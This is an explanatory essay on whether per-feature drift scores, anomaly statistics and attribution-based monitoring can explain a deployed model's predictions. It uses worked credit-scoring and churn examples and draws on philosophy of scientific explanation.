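# Can Drift and Anomaly Statistics Explain Model Behaviour?

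## What are these statistics, and what would count as explaining a prediction?

A machine-learning model is a function that its builders fit to past examples and then apply to new ones. A bank might fit one to several years of loans, each with the applicant's details (the inputs, or features) and the outcome (the label, here repaid or defaulted). After deployment, the model receives new applications and returns a risk score for each. The bank learns the correct label for an approved loan months or years later, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

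Because labels arrive late, teams monitor a deployed model partly with statistics that don't need them. These statistics compare current data, the cases the model now receives, with reference data, usually the cases from training or validation. Any difference between the two distributions is called distribution shift, or drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and practitioner writing, treats the choice of reference as part of the monitoring specification. The reference can be the training distribution, a separate dataset or a period in which somebody validated the model. The review also distinguishes feature drift, which concerns the inputs, from prediction drift and attribution drift, which concern what the model has learned.

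### One prediction on an operator's screen

Suppose the typical applicant scores 0, the bank refuses anyone above 0.4, and the model gives one applicant 0.5. A loan officer opens the monitoring screen to find out why.

One panel lists per-feature shift scores, which measure how far each feature's distribution has moved from the reference data. This month they are 0.31 for income, 0.05 for debt ratio and 0.02 for missed payments. So the distribution of applicants' incomes has changed. But the panel describes the month's applicants as a group, so it would show the same scores for an application that the model approved.

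Next to it is an anomaly score showing that this applicant is more unusual than 99 per cent of the reference cases, with an anomaly attribution that assigns most of the unusualness to the debt ratio. These numbers describe the individual applicant, but they may come from a separate detector that does not use the credit model.

The remaining panel shows the three past applicants in the training data whose details are closest to this applicant's. Two of them defaulted. This is an example-based explanation, which offers training examples as the grounds for a prediction. Which examples are closest depends on the chosen distance measure, and the credit model may depend on quite different similarities, or hardly at all on those three loans.

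### How data can shift

The joint distribution of inputs x and correct labels y is p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where p(x) is how common each kind of input is and p(y | x) is how likely each label is for that kind of input. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts shifts by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and is then given only cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the relation between image and correct label is unchanged, but the images are unlike any in the training data.

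In concept shift, p(y | x) changes. For credit, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) names a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common cause. Suppose half of all applicants have a high debt ratio and 20 per cent of those default. A recession arrives, the same kinds of people apply, and now 40 per cent of the high-debt group default. The model's estimate for that group is half what it should be, but every per-feature shift score is zero because the inputs have not changed. Inputs can change alongside the concept, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out, but they need not. The same paper ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, since no learning procedure can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the labels mean.

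Label shift (also "prior probability shift") uses the other factorisation, p(x | y) p(y). The labels become more or less common, but cases with a given label look the same as before. If 80 per cent of a clinic's flu patients cough and 20 per cent of its other patients do, a rise in flu from 10 to 30 per cent of patients raises coughing from 26 to 38 per cent. A shift score for coughing goes up, although flu patients are no more likely to cough than before. The right prediction for a coughing patient also changes, because the probability of flu rises from 31 to 63 per cent.

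Before these names settled, some authors used "concept shift" for any change in the data. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) credits Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) with compiling the standard list. The definitions don't involve the model, so they don't determine whether a shift is harmful. A shift is harmful if it lowers the model's accuracy by more than a stated margin, and benign otherwise. For example, a surge of applicants from one postcode is benign if postcode affects neither the model's score nor repayment.

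### Dividing a score among features

A feature attribution divides a model's output, or a change in it, among the input features. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) found monitoring teams tracking scores from two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, to detect attribution drift, a change over time in which features contribute most to the predictions. LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one near a single case. SHAP builds on the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a feature's added effect over all the orders in which features can be added.

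Suppose the refused applicant's income is typical and adds nothing to the score. The debt ratio alone would produce a score of 0.1, the missed payments alone 0.2, and the two together 0.5. We can add these two features in either order, so we average over both orders.

| Order | Debt ratio adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio first | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Missed payments first | 0.3 | 0.2 |
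| Average (Shapley value) | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The shares add up to the score. The two features produce 0.3 of the 0.5 separately, and the other 0.2 appears only when both are present. The method splits that 0.2 equally between them. For this applicant, the outputs now rank three different features first: income has shifted most, the debt ratio is the most unusual, and the missed payments contribute most to the score.

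*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) lists the four axioms behind the method. Efficiency requires the shares to sum to the output, less a constant. Symmetry gives equal shares to features that always add the same amount, and the null-player axiom gives zero to a feature that never adds anything. Linearity requires a feature's share for the sum of two models to equal the sum of its shares for each model. A model usually cannot run with an input missing, so the software has to fill the gap, typically with values drawn from reference data. The axioms do not specify how to fill it, and a different choice of reference data can give different shares.

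Dasgupta and his co-authors also propose two tests of whether an explanation fits the model it describes. Consistency is the probability that cases with the same explanation get the same prediction. Sufficiency is the probability that other cases to which the explanation applies get the same prediction. For example, if "contains a zebra" justifies the label "savannah" for one picture, other pictures with a zebra should get that label too. SHAP passes the consistency test by construction, because the shares fix the output, so passing is a fairly modest achievement. Both measures also depend on the data the system receives, which matters more for monitoring. An explainer for an animal classifier can safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia, so an explanation method validated on the reference data may fail after drift.

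### Four questions

"Why did the model do that?" can mean several things, and the officer's three panels are easy to misread because they all seem to answer it. Four questions distinguish the possible meanings.

| Question | In full | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What differs from the reference? | A comparison of the data, with no need to run the model |
| Output | Which differences changed the prediction? | Running the model again with those inputs altered |
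| Error | Which differences made it wrong? | The correct label, and evidence that the prediction comes right without the difference |
| Mechanism | What computation produced it? | Finding the internal components responsible and testing them by intervening on their activations |

Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) discusses a model, described by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. An attribution showing that asthma lowered the score would answer the output question correctly. The prediction was also accurate on the records, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. If a hospital used the model for triage, those patients would get less treatment, and the prediction of low risk would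 become wrong. The attribution would be the same in both situations, so it cannot distinguish the right prediction from the wrong one.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to answer the mechanism question by identifying the internal components and steps that produce a model's behaviour. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, note that the most faithful explanation of a neural network is a full description of it, which nobody can take in, so any usable explanation gives up some faithfulness for simplicity. How much it should give up depends on the reader. Schuster and Boge expect somebody debugging a model to need more detail than somebody deciding whether to accept one prediction.

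### What philosophers have required of an explanation

The four questions draw on a long debate in the philosophy of science. Carl Hempel held that we explain an event by arguing from laws and particular facts that it was to be expected. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, replied with the case of John Jones, who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Every man who regularly takes the pills avoids pregnancy, so we can soundly argue that Jones will too. But this argument doesn't explain why he did not become pregnant, because he would have avoided pregnancy without the pills.

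Salmon replaced expectation with statistical relevance. A factor C is relevant to an outcome B within a class A if the probability of B given A and C differs from the probability of B given A alone. The pills do not change the probability of the outcome for Jones, so they are not part of the explanation.

But a barometer passes this test. Storms are much more likely on days when the reading drops, and yet, as the philosopher Michael Scriven objected, the barometer does not cause the storm. A fall in atmospheric pressure causes both. Salmon's answer was a relation called screening off. A factor D screens off C from B when

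P(B | A, C, D) = P(B | A, D) ≠ P(B | A, C).

Suppose 80 per cent of days with a widespread fall in pressure bring a storm. Learning that the barometer also fell does not change that probability. But if we know only the barometer reading, learning whether the pressure actually fell can change the probability of a storm, because the barometer may be faulty. The fall in pressure therefore screens off the reading, and under Salmon's rule a factor loses its explanatory value once another screens it off. He did allow that a symptom has genuine explanatory value as long as nobody knows it is only a symptom.

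A per-feature shift score, like a barometer reading, can easily predict an outcome it doesn't cause. If a recession lowers applicants' incomes and separately makes borrowers at every income level more likely to default, the shift score for income rises together with the model's error rate. A team could use the score to forecast errors, but it adds nothing to the forecast once the team knows about the recession.

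By 1989, Salmon had given up hope of getting causes out of statistics, concluding in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)* that "statistical relevance relations, in and of themselves, have no explanatory force" and matter only as evidence for causal relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives a technical reason to agree. If pressure causes both the barometer reading and the storm, the pattern of statistical dependence is the same as if the reading caused the pressure and the pressure caused the storm, so someone who knew that pattern perfectly still could not tell from it which causal structure is real.

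Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, ties explanation to "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. A factor explains an outcome if an intervention on the factor would change the outcome. The intervention must be wholly responsible for the change in the factor, affect the outcome only through that factor, and be uncorrelated with the outcome's other causes. Moving a barometer's needle by hand meets these conditions but has no effect on the weather, so on this account the needle's position does not explain the weather.

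This experiment is unusually easy to run on a model. The officer can replace the applicant's debt ratio with a typical value, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. In the case above, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the refusal becomes an approval. This fall of 0.3 is larger than the debt ratio's Shapley share of 0.2, because the share averages the effect of changing the debt ratio for this applicant with the effect for an applicant who has no missed payments. The share therefore doesn't predict what happens when only this applicant's debt ratio changes.

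Changing one feature at a time can miss causes when an event has more than one sufficient cause. Woodward restricted his paper to general regularities partly to avoid such cases. Suppose the debt ratio and the missed payments would each be enough for a refusal. Correcting only one leaves the refusal in place, and a careless reader would conclude that neither mattered. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit, which seems closer to the truth.

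Changing a number in the model's input is also different from changing the applicant's circumstances. *FADO* (2026) distinguishes predictive attribution, which identifies the features a model uses, from causal attribution, which identifies the features to intervene on in the world. For example, paying off a debt may also change the applicant's savings and income, and the outcome depends on all three.

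Explaining a prediction also depends on what the prediction is being compared with. The philosopher Peter Lipton observed in *Making a Difference* that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", and that the answer depends on the "that". A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India has a famine rather than another country with the same drought. The government's failure to store food may explain the second contrast. On Lipton's account, explaining a contrast usually means citing a cause that is present in one case and has no counterpart in the other.

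Each panel on the officer's screen relies on a contrast. The shift scores compare this month with the reference period, and the anomaly attribution compares this applicant with typical applicants. Neither is the right contrast if the officer wants to know why the bank refused this applicant rather than the previous one, who applied in the same month. Lipton also requires the difference to be a cause of the outcome, which a comparison of inputs cannot establish.

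### The case for explanation relative to a question

Bas van Fraassen took the dependence on context much further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that an explanation is an answer to a question, and that context determines both the contrast and the kind of relevance that counts. No answer is explanatory independently of context. Someone who accepts this could fairly object to criticising a drift score for failing to answer a question that nobody was using it to answer.

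The complaint is partly right. Suppose the software raises an alarm whenever a shift score exceeds 0.25, and the score for income has reached 0.31. That score fully explains why the alarm fired, even by the stricter standards. It meets Woodward's standard because a score below 0.25 would not have raised the alarm. If last month's score was 0.08, the change also explains why the alarm fired this month but not last month. But the score does not explain why the credit model gave one applicant a 0.5.

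Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen set no limit on what counts as relevant. If context can supply any relation at all, it can supply "astral influence", and the positions of the planets would then explain when a person dies. A defender can reply that current science rules out astrology. The Encyclopedia calls this reply rather deflationary, because it doesn't help when scientists accept a result but disagree about whether it explains anything. The dispute over drift scores is of this kind, because nobody doubts that the income distribution moved. Salmon's distinction is more useful here. A person's interests determine which part of the full explanation they want, but relevance is a matter of fact. The officer can choose among the four questions, but whether the income score is relevant to the refusal depends on the model.

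An output can also be useful without explaining the prediction. Zachary Lipton gives the example of a diagnostic model that points a doctor to similar cases, which may help the doctor's judgement without revealing how the model works. Schuster and Boge defend several types of explanation for much the same reason, but warn that explanations that don't capture the model's actual processing can create an illusion of understanding.

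Trust raises a similar difficulty. Zachary Lipton points out that if trusting a model only means being confident that it will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretation serves no purpose. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares such a model to an oracle, which people can believe for extrinsic reasons such as its track record, whereas researchers in mechanistic interpretability want belief to rest on the content of an explanation. A track record is an average over many past cases, but the officer is assessing one applicant, whom the anomaly detector has just ranked as more unusual than 99 per cent of those cases.

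## What does a per-feature shift score measure?

The loan officer's screen gave income a shift score of 0.31. In banking, such a number is usually a population stability index (PSI), which measures how differently two groups of cases spread over the same set of bins. The software divides the feature's range into bins, often ten that each hold a tenth of the reference data. It then finds the share of the reference data in each bin, q_j, and the share of the current data, p_j, and computes

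PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) ln(p_j / q_j),

with one term for each bin. When a bin gains or loses share, the difference and the logarithm have the same sign, so every change adds to the total and no change cancels another. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, notes that PSI is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another, taken in both directions and added together.

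*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name "population stability index" to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis. Lewis advised taking no action below 0.10, investigating between 0.10 and 0.25, and considering a new model above 0.25. Banks still use these thresholds, although Lewis did not connect them to sample size or to any particular amount of change. DataRobot's *Data Drift tab*, the documentation for a commercial monitoring dashboard, gives a default threshold of 0.15. For a numeric feature, the dashboard uses ten bins for the range of the training data, two for values outside that range and one for missing values.

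Suppose a phone company uses a model to predict which customers will cancel. In the reference data, half of the customers live in the north and half in the south, and half of all customers are active users. This month, 80 per cent live in the north and 55 per cent are active.

PSI for region = 0.3 × ln(0.8/0.5) − 0.3 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.416

PSI for activity = 0.05 × ln(0.55/0.5) − 0.05 × ln(0.45/0.5) = 0.010

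Region is well above Lewis's upper threshold, and activity is far below the lower one.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For any value x, let F(x) be the share of cases at or below x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two datasets:

D = max |F_reference(x) − F_current(x)|.

If 30 per cent of the reference applicants and 42 per cent of the current ones earn at most £20,000, the gap at that income is 0.12. D is the largest gap at any income. The software then calculates a p-value, the probability of a D at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution, and typically raises an alarm if it is below 0.05. D measures the size of the shift, whereas the p-value also depends on the number of cases. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a change from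 50 to 50.5 per cent male, with 100,000 customers in each dataset. The p-value is 0.0015, so the test reports a shift that few bankers would care about. The PSI for the same change is 0.0001.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. It cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas PSI becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one dataset but not in the other. Du Pisanie and colleagues got an infinite PSI for outstanding balance in a simulation that left that feature's distribution unchanged, because a few customers fell into a top bin with no reference cases. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) compares the two measures and warns that Jensen–Shannon, though bounded, is less sensitive to shifts. Wasserstein distance is the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If everybody's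 income rises by £500, the distance is £500, so it reflects how far values move, which KS largely does not.

| Measure | Region | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.416 | 0.010 |
| KS statistic | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.051 | 0.0013 |
| Wasserstein distance (categories coded 0 and 1) | 0.30 | 0.05 |

### Two models, one set of scores

Suppose the phone company's model predicts that inactive customers will cancel, and does not use region. Region, the top-ranked feature, then has no effect on any prediction. The share of customers predicted to cancel falls from 50 to 45 per cent, entirely because of the change in activity.

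If the model instead predicted that every northern customer would cancel, the scores would still be 0.416 and 0.010, because the data would be the same. But the shift would now raise the share of predicted cancellations from 50 to 80 per cent, and region would account for all of the rise. The two scores cannot settle the output question, because they are the same for both models and the answers are opposite. This holds for every measure in the table, because each one takes only two distributions of a feature as input. The formulas in IBM's *Feature drift evaluation metric* (2025), which include the Jensen–Shannon distance, also use only baseline and production data, although IBM applies them to features that are important to the model.

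Region may still have an indirect effect. If 58 per cent of northerners are active and 42 per cent of southerners are, the move to the north alone would raise activity from 50 to 55 per cent. The change in region would then help to explain why the first model predicts fewer cancellations overall. But the PSI of 0.416 would be the same if activity had risen for some unrelated reason, so the operator would need to compare activity within each region to tell whether the move caused the rise.

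Du Pisanie and colleagues found a similar mismatch between scores and outcomes in a simulated credit model with 10,000 customers. In one run they changed two features in ways that offset each other, so that more customers had made no recent credit enquiries (PSI 0.095) and more had a credit card with another provider (PSI 0.205). The average probability of default barely moved, from 9.92 to 9.69 per cent. In another run they moved six features by about five percentage points each, mostly towards higher risk. All six PSIs were below 0.025, yet the average probability of default rose to 10.67 per cent. These averages are somewhat noisy, since chance alone took the figure to 10.08 per cent in a run with no shift. Still, risk changed less in the run with the larger PSIs. They conclude that none of the measures they reviewed shows the effect on the model's overall outcome.

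Calculating that effect requires information from the model. Potgieter and colleagues write a bank's average default probability as Σ p_i d_i, where p_i is the share of borrowers in risk category i and d_i is the default probability for that category. If no share moves by more than δ, the average moves by at most δ Σ d_i. For example, if the default probabilities are 1, 4 and 15 per cent and no share moves by more than five percentage points, the average moves by at most one percentage point. PSI uses the shares but not the default probabilities. Potgieter and colleagues correctly say that the model's "specific nature" is "not germane" to whether two populations resemble each other, but it greatly affects what the model predicts for them. Some dashboards therefore plot drift against a separate measure of each feature's importance to the model.

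### Changes that no single feature shows

A per-feature score can also be zero when the predictions have changed completely. Take two features, A and B, that each equal 1 in half of all cases. They are always equal in the reference data and always opposite in the current data. The model computes an exclusive-or, predicting 1 when the features differ and 0 when they match. Its predictions therefore change from all 0 to all 1, but each feature's score is zero because its own distribution is the same in both datasets.

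| A | B | Share of reference data | Share of current data | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% | 0 |

Each feature still has the value 1 in half the cases, so all four measures are zero for both features. Yet the model used to predict 0 for every case and now predicts 1. A fraud model that checks whether a card's country matches the delivery country works similarly. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) discusses a less extreme version where the dependence between two features changes while each feature keeps its own distribution.

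*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) calls one-feature tests "strictly blind to changes in correlation structure". It compares them with joint tests, which compare whole rows of data, on 20 synthetic data streams from five families, all containing concept shift with no change in the inputs. The joint tests detected every shift. PSI, Jensen–Shannon and two similar one-feature measures detected no shifts in four of the families, and detected those in the fifth only because the data generator had accidentally rescaled the label column.

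The rows in the joint tests included the correct labels, which few deployed monitors have. Using the model's predictions instead would not have helped on these streams. A fixed model gives the same prediction for the same input, so if the joint distribution of inputs stays the same, the joint distribution of inputs and predictions does too. Without labels, a joint test can detect the exclusive-or shift but not concept shift in which the input distribution stays the same.

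### Tests that try to locate the shift

A joint test normally gives one result for the whole row, so it does not show which feature moved. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2021) presents a test that tries to identify the feature. Its motivating example is a sensor network in which an attacker takes over one sensor and replays an earlier day's readings. The replayed readings have the sensor's usual distribution, so a test of that sensor alone finds nothing, but they no longer move together with the readings of nearby sensors.

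For each feature x_j, the test compares its conditional distribution, meaning its distribution given the values of all the other features, x_−j. The null hypothesis is

P_current(x_j | x_−j) = P_reference(x_j | x_−j) for every x_−j.

In the exclusive-or example, B = 1 used to imply A = 1 and now implies A = 0, so the test flags A. It flags B for the same reason. No test on these data could identify which feature was flipped, because flipping A and flipping B produce the same table.

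Estimating a conditional distribution for every feature is slow. Kulinski and colleagues instead fit a model of the joint density to each dataset and compare the gradients of the log densities. The derivative of the log joint density with respect to x_j equals that of the log conditional density of x_j given the other features, because the two densities differ only by a factor that does not contain x_j. One gradient calculation therefore gives a statistic for every feature.

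The researchers simulated 25 sensors and shuffled the readings of one, which preserved its distribution but broke its link with the others. When that sensor had shared a fair amount of information with the rest (a mutual information of 0.2), the conditional test detected the attack and identified the right sensor 96 per cent of the time, while KS tests on the individual sensors never did. When the sensor had been almost independent of the others (0.01), the conditional test succeeded only 13 per cent of the time. It also had more trouble locating several compromised sensors. With three compromised and a mutual information of 0.2, it found between 50 and 81 per cent of them, depending on how the sensors were linked.

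The method did much worse on real data in their original time order. On household energy, gas sensor and COVID-19 data, the basic version raised an alarm every time because the data were drifting naturally. After the researchers set the threshold to allow for this drift, it detected fewer than one attack in ten. A more flexible density model raised detection on the energy data to 63 per cent but located only 4 per cent of the attacks. The method also assumes that the sensors do not causally affect one another. This assumption often fails for loan data, since a fall in income can raise an applicant's debt ratio.

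*Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) trains a classifier to distinguish reference cases from current ones and treats the features most important to that classifier as the shifted ones. The deployed model may use quite different features, but someone reading a dashboard could easily mistake the classifier's feature importances for the deployed model's.

### Alarms when nothing has shifted

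With few cases, PSI can be badly wrong even as a measure of change in one feature. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on Adult Income, a standard dataset with 14 features. Singh drew each day's batch at random from the same data as the reference, so there was no drift. The PSI monitor used ten bins and a threshold of 0.2. Singh repeated each simulation five times and reported the average number of days with an alarm.

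| Cases per day | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

PSI produces so many false alarms because it adds up the random differences in every bin. With 50 cases and ten equal bins, we expect five cases in each bin, but some will get three and others seven. A bin with three adds 0.020 to the PSI, and a bin with seven adds 0.013. According to Ba, if the two samples have n and m cases, there are r bins and there is no drift, PSI × nm/(n + m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution is r − 1, so the average PSI without drift is about (r − 1)(1/n + 1/m). For ten bins and a very large reference dataset, this is 0.18 with 50 cases a day and 0.045 with 200.

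This formula accounts for Singh's result at 50 cases a day but not at 100. At 50, each feature would exceed 0.2 about 35 per cent of the time, so at least one of 14 independent features would do so almost every day. At 100, each feature would exceed 0.2 about 2 per cent of the time, which gives roughly seven days with an alarm rather than the 29 Singh reports. Rare values could plausibly explain the difference. Adult Income includes features such as country of origin, where most values are uncommon, and a single nearly empty bin can produce a large PSI. Singh also doesn't explain how the 14 results become one daily alarm.

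The KS false-alarm counts look suspiciously low. If any one of 14 independent tests at the 5 per cent level can raise an alarm, about half of the days should have a false one. Singh reports exactly the same counts with and without a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so the software may have applied the correction both times. A low count alone is also not enough to recommend a detector. Maximum mean discrepancy, a joint test, also averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days, but with default settings it detected none of the shifts Singh added, including a 20-year increase in age. At 200 cases a day, KS detected that shift on 90 per cent of the days and PSI on 84 per cent.

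A threshold that depends on the sample size removes much of the problem with PSI. For ten bins and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the table in Ba gives 0.338 when both datasets have 100 cases and 0.034 when both have 1,000. Lewis's threshold of 0.25 is therefore too low for the smaller datasets and too high for the larger ones, where the monitor would miss many real shifts. Monitoring many features requires a further correction. Ba simulated 20 features, of which five had drifted. Without a correction, 26 per cent of the flagged features had not drifted. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which adjusts the threshold to the ranked p-values, reduced this share to 5 per cent and still detected 91 per cent of the drifted features.

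## Does combining drift with feature importance explain why predictions changed?

Shift scores don't account for the model, so some monitoring products combine them with feature importance, a measure of how much the model depends on each feature. The simplest way is to multiply the two. Fiddler's *Data Drift*, the documentation for a commercial monitoring platform, defines a feature's "prediction drift impact" as its impact times its drift. Impact is the feature's average contribution to predictions on the reference data, which the software estimates by replacing the feature's values with random ones. Drift is the feature's PSI or Jensen–Shannon distance. Fiddler calls this score a heuristic but also tells users that the table listing it shows the features "responsible for the prediction drift".

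Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for running models, monitors attribution drift instead. It compares the average size of each feature's attribution between the reference data and the current data. According to Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift*, a change in an important feature's attribution "often signals" that the feature has changed in a way that can affect accuracy. Taly and Sato (2021), in *Monitoring feature attributions*, describe a case at Google from October 2019. An alert showed that one feature of a recommendation model had suddenly lost importance, and the model's accuracy had also dropped. After an engineer retrained the model, it relied on two other features instead, and accuracy recovered. The alert identified the right feature, but people had to find the cause, an infrastructure migration that had left the feature missing for many cases.

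Amazon SageMaker compares the order of the features, using a measure called normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). Let a(f) be a feature's attribution in the reference data, f_i the feature that ranks i-th there, and f′_i the feature that ranks i-th in the current data. Then

nDCG = [Σ a(f′_i) / log₂(i + 1)] / [Σ a(f_i) / log₂(i + 1)].

The score is 1 if the feature ranking has not changed, and it falls most when a feature with a high reference attribution moves down. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* uses a college admissions model as an example.

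| Feature | Reference attribution | Current attribution |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grades | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The order has reversed, so the numerator of nDCG is 0.05/1 + 0.50/1.58 + 0.70/2 = 0.715. The denominator is 0.70/1 + 0.50/1.58 + 0.05/2 = 1.040. The ratio is 0.69, and SageMaker raises an alert below 0.90. nDCG uses only the order of the current attributions, so it would be 1 if they had all fallen by 90 per cent and kept their original order. If only SAT score and grades had swapped places, it would be 0.93, which is too high for an alert. AWS claims less than the other two companies. It says only that such a drift warrants a closer look at the model.

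### A high score for a feature that changed nothing

Multiplying drift by importance corrects one mistake, which is attributing changed predictions to a feature the model ignores. The phone company's first model ignored region, so region's impact and product are both zero, despite its PSI of 0.416. Features that the model uses are harder to assess this way.

Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone who earns less than £20,000 or has recently missed a payment. In the reference data, 30 per cent of applicants earn less than £20,000, 50 per cent earn between £20,000 and £40,000, and 20 per cent earn more. Five per cent of each income group have recently missed a payment. This month the three income shares are 30, 20 and 50 per cent, and 10 per cent of each group have recently missed a payment. The refusal rate rises from 33.5 to 37 per cent.

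| Feature | Impact | PSI | Product | Effect on refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.22 | None |
| Missed payments | 0.07 | 0.037 | 0.0025 | +3.5 points |

Impact here is the share of predictions that change when the feature gets a random value. The product of drift and impact is almost 90 times larger for income than for missed payments, yet income explains none of the rise, because the share of applicants with incomes below £20,000 is the same as before. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) makes the general objection that a model can be robust to a shift in a feature that is important to it.

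The product can also be far too low. In the exclusive-or example, both features have a drift of zero, so both products are zero even though every prediction has changed. Now suppose a fraud flag is off for every case in the reference data. Replacing it with a random reference value changes nothing, so its impact is zero. If a bug then switches the flag on for everyone and the model refuses them all, the product is still zero.

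### Comparing attributions before and after

Attribution drift does better on the bank example because it uses the deployed model's behaviour on current data. The model uses income only to check whether it is below £20,000, so the attributions for income stay the same, while the average attribution for missed payments rises.

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) compares the whole distribution of attributions instead of averages or ranks. The method computes SHAP values for held-out reference cases and current cases, then trains a classifier to tell from a case's SHAP values which dataset it came from. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell, and a higher value indicates explanation shift. The classifier's coefficients suggest which features the model is using differently.

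Testing SHAP values for drift can reveal changes that tests on individual features miss. In one simulation, the model predicted the product of two features whose correlation rose from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 cases in each dataset, KS tests on the two features found no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but the same tests on their SHAP values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

For detecting change, though, explanation shift has only a small advantage over monitoring the predictions. When Mougan and colleagues raised the correlation between two features in steps, their explanation shift score followed it closely (r = 0.99), but so did the Wasserstein distance between the old and new predictions (0.97). SageMaker's nDCG followed it less closely (0.52). In a test on US income data, the researchers gradually added people from a racial group that was absent from the training data. A KS test on the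 raw inputs tracked the size of that group about as well (0.99) as explanation shift did (0.98).

The method is therefore attractive mainly because it identifies specific features. For a model trained on data from Californians in 2014 and applied to other places in 2018, it found the largest shift in Puerto Rico and ranked place of birth first among the features. That ranking is plausible, but the researchers did not restore the old distribution of birthplaces to see whether the predictions changed back.

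Attributions can also shift when the distribution of predictions hasn't changed. For example, a model might add two features, one ranging from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2. If the features swap ranges, both sets of attributions change, but the sums have the same distribution as before. More worryingly, attributions can stay the same when a model starts to fail. Taly and Sato describe a task where the correct label is the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂, but x₂ is always 0 in training, so the model learns to predict x₁. If x₂ becomes 1 for every case, every prediction is wrong, but the attribution for x₂ stays at zero. Mougan and colleagues show that their method also misses pure concept shift.

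Some attribution drift comes from the attribution method itself. Taly and Sato say that when a model simply adds its features, a change in the correlation between them doesn't change any feature's attributions. Mougan and colleagues derive the opposite for a linear model. Both can be right, because they fill in missing features differently. In their derivation, Mougan and colleagues estimate a missing feature from the others, so the new correlation affects the attribution. It would have no effect if the missing value were drawn independently of the other features. *VARSHAP* (2025) reports a related problem, in which one feature's SHAP value at an unaffected point went from positive to negative after a change that affected only a distant group of cases.

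Retraining adds more noise. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found that the most important feature changed in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. When two features carry nearly the same information, retraining with a different random seed reverses their importance ranking half the time. The SHAP values are correct for each model, but a team comparing attributions before and after retraining could easily mistake the effect of a new seed for a real-world change.

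### Dividing up the change itself

A more direct approach is to divide the change in predictions among the features. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) proposes a method of this kind, called GroupShapley. It sorts the reference cases and the current cases by prediction and pairs them in that order. It then swaps features between paired cases, runs the model, and averages each feature's effect on the distance between the two sets of predictions.

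One test of GroupShapley used a simulated salary model with three days of data. On the second day, a bug wrote "springfield" without its capital letter, and the model treated everyone as living in the other, lower-paid town. GroupShapley correctly gave location on that day the most credit for the change in predictions. Another method, which takes the most important features of a classifier trained to detect the drift, also identified location at first. But when the researchers added a drift in years of experience, which barely affects the predicted salary, that method identified experience instead.

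Each feature's contribution depends on how the user measures the change in predictions. Suppose a model computes x − y, and x goes from 0 to 1 while y goes from 0 to 2. With the difference in average prediction, x's contribution is +1 and y's is −2. With Wasserstein distance, x's contribution is 0 and y's is 1. Shanbhag and colleagues consider both answers defensible.

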